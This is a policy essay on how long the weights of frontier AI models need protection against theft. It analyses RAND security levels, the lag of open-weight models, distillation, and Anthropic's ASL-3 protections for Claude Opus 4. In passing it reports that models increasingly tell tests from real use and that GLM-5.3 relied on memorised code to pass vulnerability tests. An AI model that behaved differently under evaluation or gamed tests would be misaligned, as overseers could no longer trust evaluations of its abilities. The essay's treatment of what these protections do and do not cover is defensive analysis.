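# How long the weights of frontier AI models need protection: keeping a lead over rivals and preventing misuse

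## What is being protected, from whom, and why time matters

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models on guarded servers and sell access to the models. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have released open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Protection matters most for frontier models, which are at least as capable as the best models that existed when they were developed. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights could give a rival state technology it had not managed to build, or help criminals with tasks the developer's own service refuses to do.

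There is less agreement on how long to protect model weights than on whether to protect them. A model that leads the field this year may be unremarkable in two years, and strong protection costs money and slows work for as long as it stays in place.

### Why a copy is enough, and why nobody can take it back

A language model produces text by running the user's words through a very long series of multiplications, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training is the expensive process of finding them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, is the standard study of how to protect them. It draws on interviews with about thirty experts on how the weights might be stolen and how to prevent it. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's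 Gemini Ultra. Without the weights, someone who wants such a model has to spend that money again, and gather the data and the research as well.

To run the model, someone who has the file needs only computing power and the architecture, the plan for how the numbers fit together. RAND estimated the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or about 750 words. A thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

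Stolen weights are more ready to use than other things a thief might take from an AI company. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares weights with the training methods behind them. A stolen method can improve many later models, but only for someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Stolen weights work at once, and the thief can also fine-tune them, which means training them a little further. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee's short catalogue of motives, includes fine-tuning to remove a model's safety training. The developer's other safeguards, such as watching for dangerous requests and closing accounts, run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy.

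A thief still has to pay to run a stolen model, which *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) treats as a reason to worry less about theft. Developers increasingly get better answers by letting a model compute for longer on each question. The paper argues that, at the scale on which the leading models serve the public, this computing would cost far more than training the stolen model did. The cost is a real obstacle for a state that wants to run the model across its economy, but a smaller one for a group that wants a few hundred answers, and it falls as chips and software get cheaper.

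A developer whose model weights leak has no remedy like those available after most breaches, such as cancelling stolen bank cards or patching software and resetting passwords. In early 2023 Meta was giving its LLaMA model only to approved applicants. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), the weights leaked on 3 March, Meta at first fought to take down the spreading copies, and in July it published the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, and cites this episode along with a leak at the French company Mistral that came to light in January 2024.

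Hosting sites can delete the files they hold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this deters many casual users. But determined users can find another host or a private copy. Copies don't wear out, so a thief who can do little with the weights this year can wait for cheaper chips, better software around the model, or a more skilled accomplice. Security at the time of the theft therefore has to account for every later use, including uses nobody foresaw.

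### Who might steal it, and what stopping them takes

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by what they can put into a single operation. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number and those below it. The table lists the classes as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them, with a few of the measures RAND adds at each level.

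| Class and level | Typical attackers | Resources for one operation | Some measures new at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Access controls and logs, multifactor login |
| OC2, SL2 | Professional hackers working alone | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
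| OC3, SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Software interface that hinders copying, two independent layers of defence |
| OC4, SL4 | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware cap on the rate of output, four layers |
| OC5, SL5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Completely isolated network, eight layers |

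RAND puts insiders in the third class alongside crime syndicates because defence against either takes a comparable investment. A disgruntled researcher has a tiny fraction of a syndicate's money but already has a way in. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, whereas an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. The billion-dollar ceiling has a precedent in Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that it reportedly cost about that much.

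Brundage's early 2025 essay argues for guarding weights but acknowledges that the delays are a bigger burden than the direct spending on staff and equipment. Fewer employees can access the model, fewer people look at each research problem, and products ship later. No developer then led its closest competitor by more than a few months, so a company that alone adopted a measure that halved its research speed would fall behind.

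Weights are the easiest of a company's secrets to protect because they run to terabytes, almost nobody needs direct access to them, and a data centre can limit how fast information leaves it.

The burden on a company rises steeply with the security level. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, which amount to thorough ordinary good practice. At SL4, a company has to narrow every route to the weights until people can inspect what remains by hand, and it may have to change how it sets up its data centres. At SL5, its engineers may not plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in a running product. The experts disagreed most about the measures that do the most harm to productivity. Some thought weights are not secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

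In 2024 Nevo and colleagues judged it infeasible to protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable states, and suggested that the missing security measures might take about five years to develop. No model has stayed at the frontier that long. A company that builds SL5 security is therefore building it for a series of models, some of which do not exist yet, and needs to decide how long to protect each one at that level.

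### Two goals with different end dates

One reason to guard weights is to keep a lead over a rival state. Banerjee imagines a future OpenAI model, used only inside the company, that makes its AI research go five times as fast. A country behind in the race could steal the model, run it in its own laboratories and leap ahead. The strategic value of the weights is what the rival gains from the copy beyond what it already has. That value runs out once the rival has an adequate substitute, meaning another model that serves the same purpose about as well, whether the rival trained it or downloaded it.

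How long a rival must wait to match a model without stealing it depends partly on money. A thief saves the cost of training an equally good model, and that cost falls about fourfold a year, according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. At that rate a rival could match a model that cost $78 million for about $20 million a year later, $5 million after two years and a little over $1 million after three. These figures leave out engineers and data, and a state cut off from advanced chips might wait longer than they suggest. Banerjee still concludes that if open-weight models trail the frontier by only a couple of months, frontier weights add little for a thief who can use the open ones. This reasoning doesn't apply to his example of the unreleased model, because nobody outside the company has anything like it yet.

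The other reason is to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-government attackers from getting dangerous help. If a gang with no trained hackers wanted to break into a hospital's computers, the developer's own service would refuse the request and might close the account, but a stolen copy without its safety training might do the work. An earlier RAND study found no statistically significant benefit from AI help on hacking tasks, and its participants almost never succeeded at the harder ones. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) finds that by April 2026 AI had made hacking capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. The change came with newer systems, so it is evidence of how fast the hazard arrives but little evidence of how much an old copy gains from better tools.

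Weights may need protection against misuse for years after they stop providing a lead over rivals, because a rival's substitute may be a closed model that malicious people can't use. Protection against misuse is no longer needed when those people can get something as useful elsewhere, usually an open-weight model, or when society can withstand what the model helps people do, for instance because software makers have fixed the vulnerabilities it could find. The prospect of society becoming able to withstand misuse can justify a planned delay to give defenders a head start. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) uses a welfare calculation to estimate that the best head start is 1.72 years under its baseline assumptions.

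Nevo and colleagues list about 38 ways to steal weights, and about a dozen of them are probably beyond attackers without state backing. SL3 might therefore be enough to prevent misuse, but only if no state steals the weights and lets others get them. Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to publish a stolen model, since admitting the theft would hurt them diplomatically, and he expects only countries in the AI race to buy one. He may be right about what states intend, but a stolen copy would be only as safe as the thief's own security, which the developer can't control.

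### Absolute and marginal hazard

Whether a model "adds no hazard" depends on what it is compared with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, distinguishes absolute risk, the total amount, from marginal risk, the increase over some baseline. The same distinction applies to the misuse hazard of weights, the harm that malicious people could do with them.

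Invented numbers can illustrate the difference between absolute and marginal hazard. Suppose a certain kind of attack would have a 1% chance of happening each year if no AI model existed. Open-weight models raise the chance to 1.2%, and a guarded frontier model would raise it to 2% if it leaked. The absolute hazard after a leak is 2%, and the model's marginal hazard, what it adds beyond its adequate substitutes, is 0.8 percentage points. Two years later, better open-weight models have raised the chance to 1.9% without any leak, so a leak would add only 0.1 points. Guarding the same weights now prevents an eighth as much added risk as it did at first, even though the world has become more dangerous.

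The increase has to be measured in absolute terms, as percentage points or expected deaths. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

People disagree about which baseline to use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world with only the technology of about 2023 with one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available, and reports that developers are inconsistent about which they use. In the example above, the leaked model adds one percentage point compared with a world without AI, even in the later year. If each of ten successive models adds 0.1 percentage points over the one before, every developer can truthfully report a tiny increase while the total rises by one point. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*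 (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

GovAI found that some companies' safety frameworks already let them weaken their safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* dismisses this reasoning as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems, and compares it to running a biology laboratory with a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic.

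The objection is strong against the argument that a company may build or release a model because others will do so anyway. It is weaker once a dangerous substitute is already out, because securing one company's weights cannot recall the copies that strangers already hold. Marginal hazard is the right measure for deciding how long to guard the weights, provided that the baseline includes only models that malicious people can actually get. That excludes a competitor's expected release, and also a competitor's closed model as long as its safeguards work.

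### Downgrade, publish, archive

A developer has to apply these considerations when it decides whether to downgrade, publish or archive a model. Downgrading means guarding the weights less strictly than before, which frees staff and secure machines for newer models. The developer can later restore the old level of protection, but it cannot recover copies stolen in the meantime. Once it publishes the weights, securing particular copies has no value, as RAND observes. Archiving means storing a model the developer no longer serves to users, along with the versions it saved during training. Archived checkpoints earn nothing and few people think about them, and RAND lists finding an additional, less secure copy as one way to steal weights.

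## GPT-4 from 2023 to 2026: how strategic value decays

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and for about a year nobody could download a model as good. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single score. GPT-4's launch version scores 126, and Llama 2 70B, which Meta published four months later, scores 113. That 13-point gap is larger than the 8 points between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A rival with a stolen copy of GPT-4 would not have had to wait for something better than Llama 2 or spend the reported $78 million it took to train GPT-4.

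The table shows how open-weight models approached and then passed GPT-4. Its last column compares their training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) with GPT-4's, which Epoch estimates at 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Released | Score | Training compute relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | July 2023 | 113 | 4% |
| Yi-34B | 01.AI | November 2023 | 117 | 3% |
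| Mixtral 8x22B | Mistral | April 2024 | 121 | 11% |
| Qwen2 72B | Alibaba | June 2024 | 125 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 128 | 180% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 133 | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 141 | 23% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 148 | 28% |

The scores for Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 come from the October 2025 edition of the index, and the others from the May 2026 edition. The two editions differ by less than a point in their scores for the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

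That version scores 122, a little below the launch version, so Mixtral was within a point of it by April 2024. Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 removed any doubt that summer. Open-weight models therefore took between 13 and 16 months to match GPT-4. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, the model that caught up was Llama 3.1 405B, also after more than a year, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

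Meta reached GPT-4's level by spending more than OpenAI had, while Alibaba did it with about a seventh of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI estimates that Meta, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral have all trained models with at least as much compute as GPT-4. Google almost certainly has too, since its Gemini Ultra reportedly cost more than twice as much to train. DeepSeek overtook GPT-4 without training a model on that much compute. In August 2025, OpenAI itself published gpt-oss-120b, which scores 15 points higher than GPT-4 and is free to download. After that, stealing GPT-4 would not have helped anyone get ahead of a rival.

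### How long a lead lasts now

GPT-4's lead was unusually long. Later frontier models have kept theirs for months, though how many months depends on who is measuring.

Epoch's May 2026 study measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the frontier on each day from 1 January to 28 May, and published the average. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. The test is lenient because Epoch recalculated the scores from randomly redrawn benchmark results and counted the open-weight model as level with the older frontier model if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the draws. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

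The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models with a technique also used in school examinations. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures. A model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)) chance of solving a task with difficulty δ. The tasks cover hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and some come from tests that CAISI does not publish. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro this way in April 2026 and published the result on 1 May. In July it published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

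Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures only hacking. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short tasks, the hardest of which usually need a specialist with ten years' experience. It also uses a simulated company network, in which a model has to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Two later estimates bring the series up to the end of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index for hacking, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

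| Measured by | Published | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | Best available, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
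| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

There is no clear trend in these figures. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the followers got closer on its tests, while the general lag that Epoch measures grew slightly. The same model can also be four months behind at hacking and six months behind overall.

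The three- and four-month figures probably understate what a rival would gain from theft. Epoch's four months corresponds to an average gap of 8 points, roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI took more than eight months to cover. The choice of figure also matters for regulation, because rules such as the US AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 use the best open-weight model as their reference point.

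### Why an unreleased model is the richest target

The lag limits how much time a thief can gain. Suppose open-weight models match each frontier model four months after its release. A rival that steals the weights on release day is then ahead of the free alternative for at most four months. If it steals them three months after release, it gains at most one month, and after four months it gains nothing. If it steals them six months before release, while the developer is still testing the model or using it only in-house, it can gain up to ten months. With a lag of eight months, CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same early theft would gain up to fourteen.

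These figures are maximums, because a thief needs time to get the model running and a rival that already has a strong closed model would gain less time from the theft. The subtraction also implies that a model's strategic value is highest before the public has heard of it, when the developer may still be moving copies between research teams and saving new versions every few days. A company that waits until launch day to apply its strongest protection leaves the weights less secure during the months when they are most valuable.

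Epoch also notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so a lag measured only between released models does not account for them.

### Cheaper training and dearer running

The value of stolen weights can be measured in money as well as in time. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that their monetary value falls quickly under certain conditions. He considers a case in which training compute stops growing at about the level of GPT-4, and developers improve their models by letting them use a hundred times as much compute on each task. A thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which falls about fourfold a year, and would still have to pay for the extra compute that supplies the rest of the model's ability.

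Ord's rule of thumb is that using ten times as much compute to run a model on a task improves the result about as much as using five times as much compute to train it. By this rule, a hundredfold increase in running compute improves results about as much as a 25-fold increase in training compute. Someone who steals the weights would have to supply the extra running compute to get this improvement.

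GPT-4's history supports the first half of the argument. Alibaba matched the model fifteen months later with a seventh of the compute, so the compute required fell nearly fivefold a year, not counting any savings from cheaper chips. One pair of models is weak evidence for a rate, but this rate is close to the one Ord cites.

The second half of Ord's argument depends on training compute levelling off, which has not happened everywhere. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used three times GPT-4's training compute, Grok 3 used 17 times and Grok 4 used 24 times, though it labels the GPT-5 and Grok 4 figures speculative. Open-weight models are also getting larger. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open model, and Zvi's *On Kimi K3* attributes many of its gains to size. So Ord's argument holds for any one model as it ages, but not for the frontier as a whole. Stealing the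 newest model today saves more computation than stealing GPT-4 did in 2023.

Ord also considers what happens if developers use the extra compute during training. A developer can let a model work slowly through hard problems, then train a successor to reach the same answers quickly. Google's DeepMind used a version of this method to train AlphaGo Zero, its program for the board game Go. After several rounds, the weights contain ability that would otherwise require more compute each time the model runs, and a thief who takes the weights gets that ability too.

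Cheap competing models may do more than running costs to make old weights worthless. AISI compared Anthropic's Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, on the short hacking tasks that both solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. A rival that can get the same result for less than a fortieth of the price has little reason to steal the older model for that work. The comparison favors DeepSeek, though, because its model got less far than Opus 4.5 in the simulated network, and a state would presumably want help with harder tasks.

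### Equal scores, unequal models

All of this depends on the follower really having caught up. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, its own benchmark results put the model about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI's wider set of tests put it eight months behind. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6, one of the models it had appeared to match. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it is hard to attribute the difference to cherry-picking by CAISI.

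Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the LessWrong forum, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. The post also says that private tests might exaggerate the lag, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, some of which may serve a degraded version.

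Code memorized in training can also inflate scores. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests in which the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the gap between open and closed models.

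The most informative comparisons involve work that people want done. DeepSeek's R1 drew wide attention in January 2025 for nearly matching OpenAI's best reasoning model, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic's fortune. Kimi K3 was still far behind at exploiting software flaws, however. In a joint test by AISI and CAISI, reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. The leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

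That gap may already be closing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic in late September by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks without human help. Only five months earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it knew of with that ability. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see a free competitor, but the timing it reports is broadly in line with Barry's figure of six to seven months.

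A developer deciding when a model has lost its strategic value should therefore plan on closer to eight months than four, and test the supposed substitute on the tasks a rival would want it for.

### Followers who learn from the leader

The lag also depends partly on how well the leaders protect their models. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. A follower that collects enough answers from a frontier model's public service can get some of the benefit of the weights without stealing them. Zvi thinks distillation from Anthropic's models explains part of Kimi K3's progress, though nowhere near all of it. Several leading Chinese companies dispute that they owe their advances to distillation.

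The leaders have begun to make catching up harder, and the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that these two measures could lengthen the lag, then three to six months, to as much as nine. It also cited a Reuters report that Zhipu had pushed back its release schedule because it lacked chips. The nine-month figure is a projection, and Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro came out later, but a longer lag is still plausible.

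If followers keep up by copying, a short lag is not evidence that copying does little harm. A company that relaxes its security because the lag is only four months may be relying on a figure that its own leaks helped to shorten. If it stops the leaks, the lag grows and its weights stay valuable for longer.

Distillation also makes the early theft in the worked example look worse. A follower cannot distill a model that only the developer's staff can use, so that part of catching up has to wait until release. Keeping a model in-house for six months may therefore also delay the free substitute, and a thief who already has the weights benefits from the whole delay.

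### When a short lead is worth more than it looks

The same lead in months can represent different amounts of progress. Zvi observes that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind the frontier than earlier Chinese models, but that "the months are denser now", with more progress in each.

The extreme case is a model that speeds up AI research. If a rival had a stolen copy of Banerjee's hypothetical in-house model, which makes research go five times as fast, for three months before an equally good model became available to everyone, it would do as much research as it normally does in fifteen months. That is twelve months' more progress than it would have made without the theft. The weights would lose their strategic value when the substitute arrived, but the rival would keep the extra progress in the form of better training methods and a better next model. In this example, the three-month lag is useful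 for deciding when to stop guarding the weights, but it is a poor measure of the harm a theft would do before then.

The result depends heavily on the multiplier. With a speed-up of 10%, three months with the stolen model give the thief about nine extra days of research. Banerjee's multiplier of five is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. Banerjee also suspects that an unreleased model may not be worth much to a thief if it does not speed up research.

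The strategic value of stolen weights also depends on chips. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model can run millions of copies of it. If each task needs a hundred times more compute, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. A rival with a small fraction of the developer's chips could run only a small fraction as many AI researchers, and no amount of stolen software would make up for that. Chip export controls and weight security both protect the developer's lead, so if one fails, the other becomes more important.

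### Training methods last differently

A thief can learn from stolen weights how the model's parts fit together, but little about how the developer produced the weights. Banerjee expects the file alone to reveal few research secrets, though he thinks an intruder good enough to take the weights has probably taken many of the secrets too. One break-in can therefore yield both weights and research secrets, which lose their value at different times.

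In a 2026 RAND report that extends the organisation's work on weights to training methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways an attacker might obtain algorithmic insights, their term for the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. A company cannot lock these insights in one place as it can a file of weights, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of staff. Some fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. The researchers' main remedy is compartmentalisation, letting each person see only the part of the work they need. At the higher security levels, this could extend to isolated buildings and limits on travel and remote work.

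A training method remains useful after an open-weight model catches up with the model it produced. If the method halves the compute needed for training, a rival that learns it saves that compute on every later run, until it would have found the method anyway or something better replaces it. A rival short of chips gains the most, since the saving has the same effect as doubling its computing capacity for training. A company can infer almost nothing about when this advantage ends from the date a good open-weight model appears. RAND's framework leaves each organisation to decide which insights deserve protection, weighing their value and potential for misuse against the cost.

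But methods do not always outlast weights. By mid-2024 Alibaba could match GPT-4 with a seventh of its compute, so its engineers would have learned only a less efficient way to do what they already did from the full recipe for GPT-4. A company can also lose an insight without any break-in, because people change employers and talk to each other.

Banerjee points out that if a developer trains a model on its own internal documents, a thief could ask the stolen model for the company's research secrets. Those weights need guarding for as long as the secrets matter, even long after anyone can download a better model.

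## Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons: a hazard that does not fade with the frontier

GPT-4 stopped being worth stealing once anyone could download a better model, but the weights of a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would stay dangerous. They would help the amateur at least as much in 2030 as on the day they were stolen, even if many stronger models had come out by then. Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025 when it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

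### Why Anthropic protected Opus 4 before it was sure

The rules came from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards. All of Anthropic's earlier models had needed only ASL-2, which for security means stopping most opportunistic thieves. A model needs ASL-3 once it reaches certain capability thresholds. The threshold that mattered for Opus 4 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic set a higher threshold for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme that has its own experts, and expected those models to need ASL-4.

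Anthropic did not claim at launch that Opus 4 had crossed the lower threshold. Its policy requires it to treat a model as above the threshold unless it can show that the model is comfortably below. It had shown this for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on tests that stand in for weapons work. Some outside testers said it performed differently in kind from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4 improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold. Anthropic also wanted practice with the new protections before it was certain to need them.

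Other developers were in the same position. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the International AI Safety Report that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Taking precautions when in doubt makes particular sense for weights, because a company can later drop a precaution it didn't need but cannot undo a theft.

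Anthropic gives few details of the attacks it has in mind, to avoid encouraging them. It says that making these weapons takes a lot of knowledge and hands-on skill, that attempts often fail, and that a model would mostly help through repeated exchanges over a long period. The protections are therefore meant to prevent this extended help, not to hide single facts that anyone can look up. A malicious user of the official service would have to get past its filters repeatedly, giving Anthropic many chances to notice, but someone with a copy of the weights could ask unlimited questions with nobody watching.

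### What the protections cover and whom they leave out

Anthropic describes more than 100 security controls, most of them standard practice at careful companies. Employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically. Company laptops run only approved software. Changes to sensitive code need extra review. Partners that host the model must have equivalent controls. About 5.2% of the staff worked on security or related jobs at launch, near the bottom of the 5 to 10% range that Anthropic's policy called for.

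The least conventional control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's file is one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second, copying the file out would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, even for an intruder who had broken through every other defense. The unusual traffic might reveal the theft in that time. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult.

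ASL-3 security is meant to stop activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees without access to the systems that handle the weights, and state hackers who use broad techniques against many targets at once. It is not meant to stop state programmes that single out Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can devise new kinds of attack, or insiders who have access to those systems or can request it. RAND's third security level, SL3, should stop insiders too, so the two standards are not interchangeable.

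Anthropic excluded the state programmes and the ten groups because it expected its tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A government that already employs weapons scientists gains little from a model that can bring an undergraduate up to a basic level.

Anthropic widened its exclusion of insiders on 14 May 2025, the month it launched Opus 4. Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the company was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the safeguards, than from theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model.

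Both reasons depend on what the thief does with the weights. A single employee who posted them online would give large numbers of people an unguarded model, which is the outcome Anthropic fears from a jailbreak. Anthropic aims to strengthen its filters against a newly discovered jailbreak within days or weeks, but it could do nothing about published weights. Banerjee points out that states have little to gain from publishing stolen weights, which makes excluding states easier to defend than excluding an employee who steals for ideological reasons.

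### A threshold that newer models do not move

Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the biological threshold by comparing what attackers could do with full access to it and what they could do with the online resources of 2023. It assumes the attackers have funding and up to a year to work, but start without specialised expertise. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that the comparison is hard to make in practice, and says it aims to measure risk relative to the world in 2023.

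A developer worried only about rivals can use the lag of open-weight models to estimate when a model's weights will stop mattering. The lag can't be used this way for misuse, because the comparison is fixed at 2023. If Opus 4 can significantly help an undergraduate who has only 2023's resources, it will still be able to do so when it is far behind the frontier, even if free models offer the same help. Anthropic's 2026 policy kept a similar comparison for a more demanding threshold on novel weapons, which refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

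The 2025 policy requires Anthropic to show that attackers are highly unlikely to get information from its public service that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools". This test becomes easier to pass each year as open-weight models improve and more tools become available. The security standard contains no such comparison, because it concerns only whether thieves can take the weights. Read literally, the policy therefore lets Anthropic relax the safeguards on its public service over time but gives it no equivalent way to relax weight security.

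### What could lift the protections

Anthropic could still reduce Opus 4's protections for other reasons, such as finding that the model never needed such strong ones. It was still evaluating the model at launch, and said that if the model proved to be below the threshold, "we may remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections". Such a change would mean that Anthropic had overestimated the danger, not that a real danger had passed.

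Proving that a model is safe enough has become harder since then. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canadian legislators that today's tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang also recounts Anthropic's warning in February 2026, about its later model Opus 4.6, that it might soon be difficult or impossible to rule out the next threshold, which concerns help to state programmes.

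In the 2025 policy, Anthropic also wrote that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or is about to, and this poses a serious risk to the world. Its reason is that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered the safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

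The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause with stricter conditions. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a model with the same dangerous ability without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. The February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework makes the point more loosely, warning that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless developers across the industry apply them.

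Anthropic's clause was easier to invoke than OpenAI's, since a rival only had to be close to the threshold, and it set no minimum for the weakened safeguards. OpenAI's clause did set a minimum, but only slightly above the rival's safeguards. Both clauses depend on what another company does, whereas the value of guarding weights depends on what malicious people can get. If a rival's closed chatbot gives dangerous answers because its filters are poor, the rival can repair the filters or shut down the service. If Anthropic responded by storing its weights less securely, it would accept a permanent risk because of a problem that might last a month. An open-weight model with the same ability would be a much better reason to relax security, because nobody can withdraw it.

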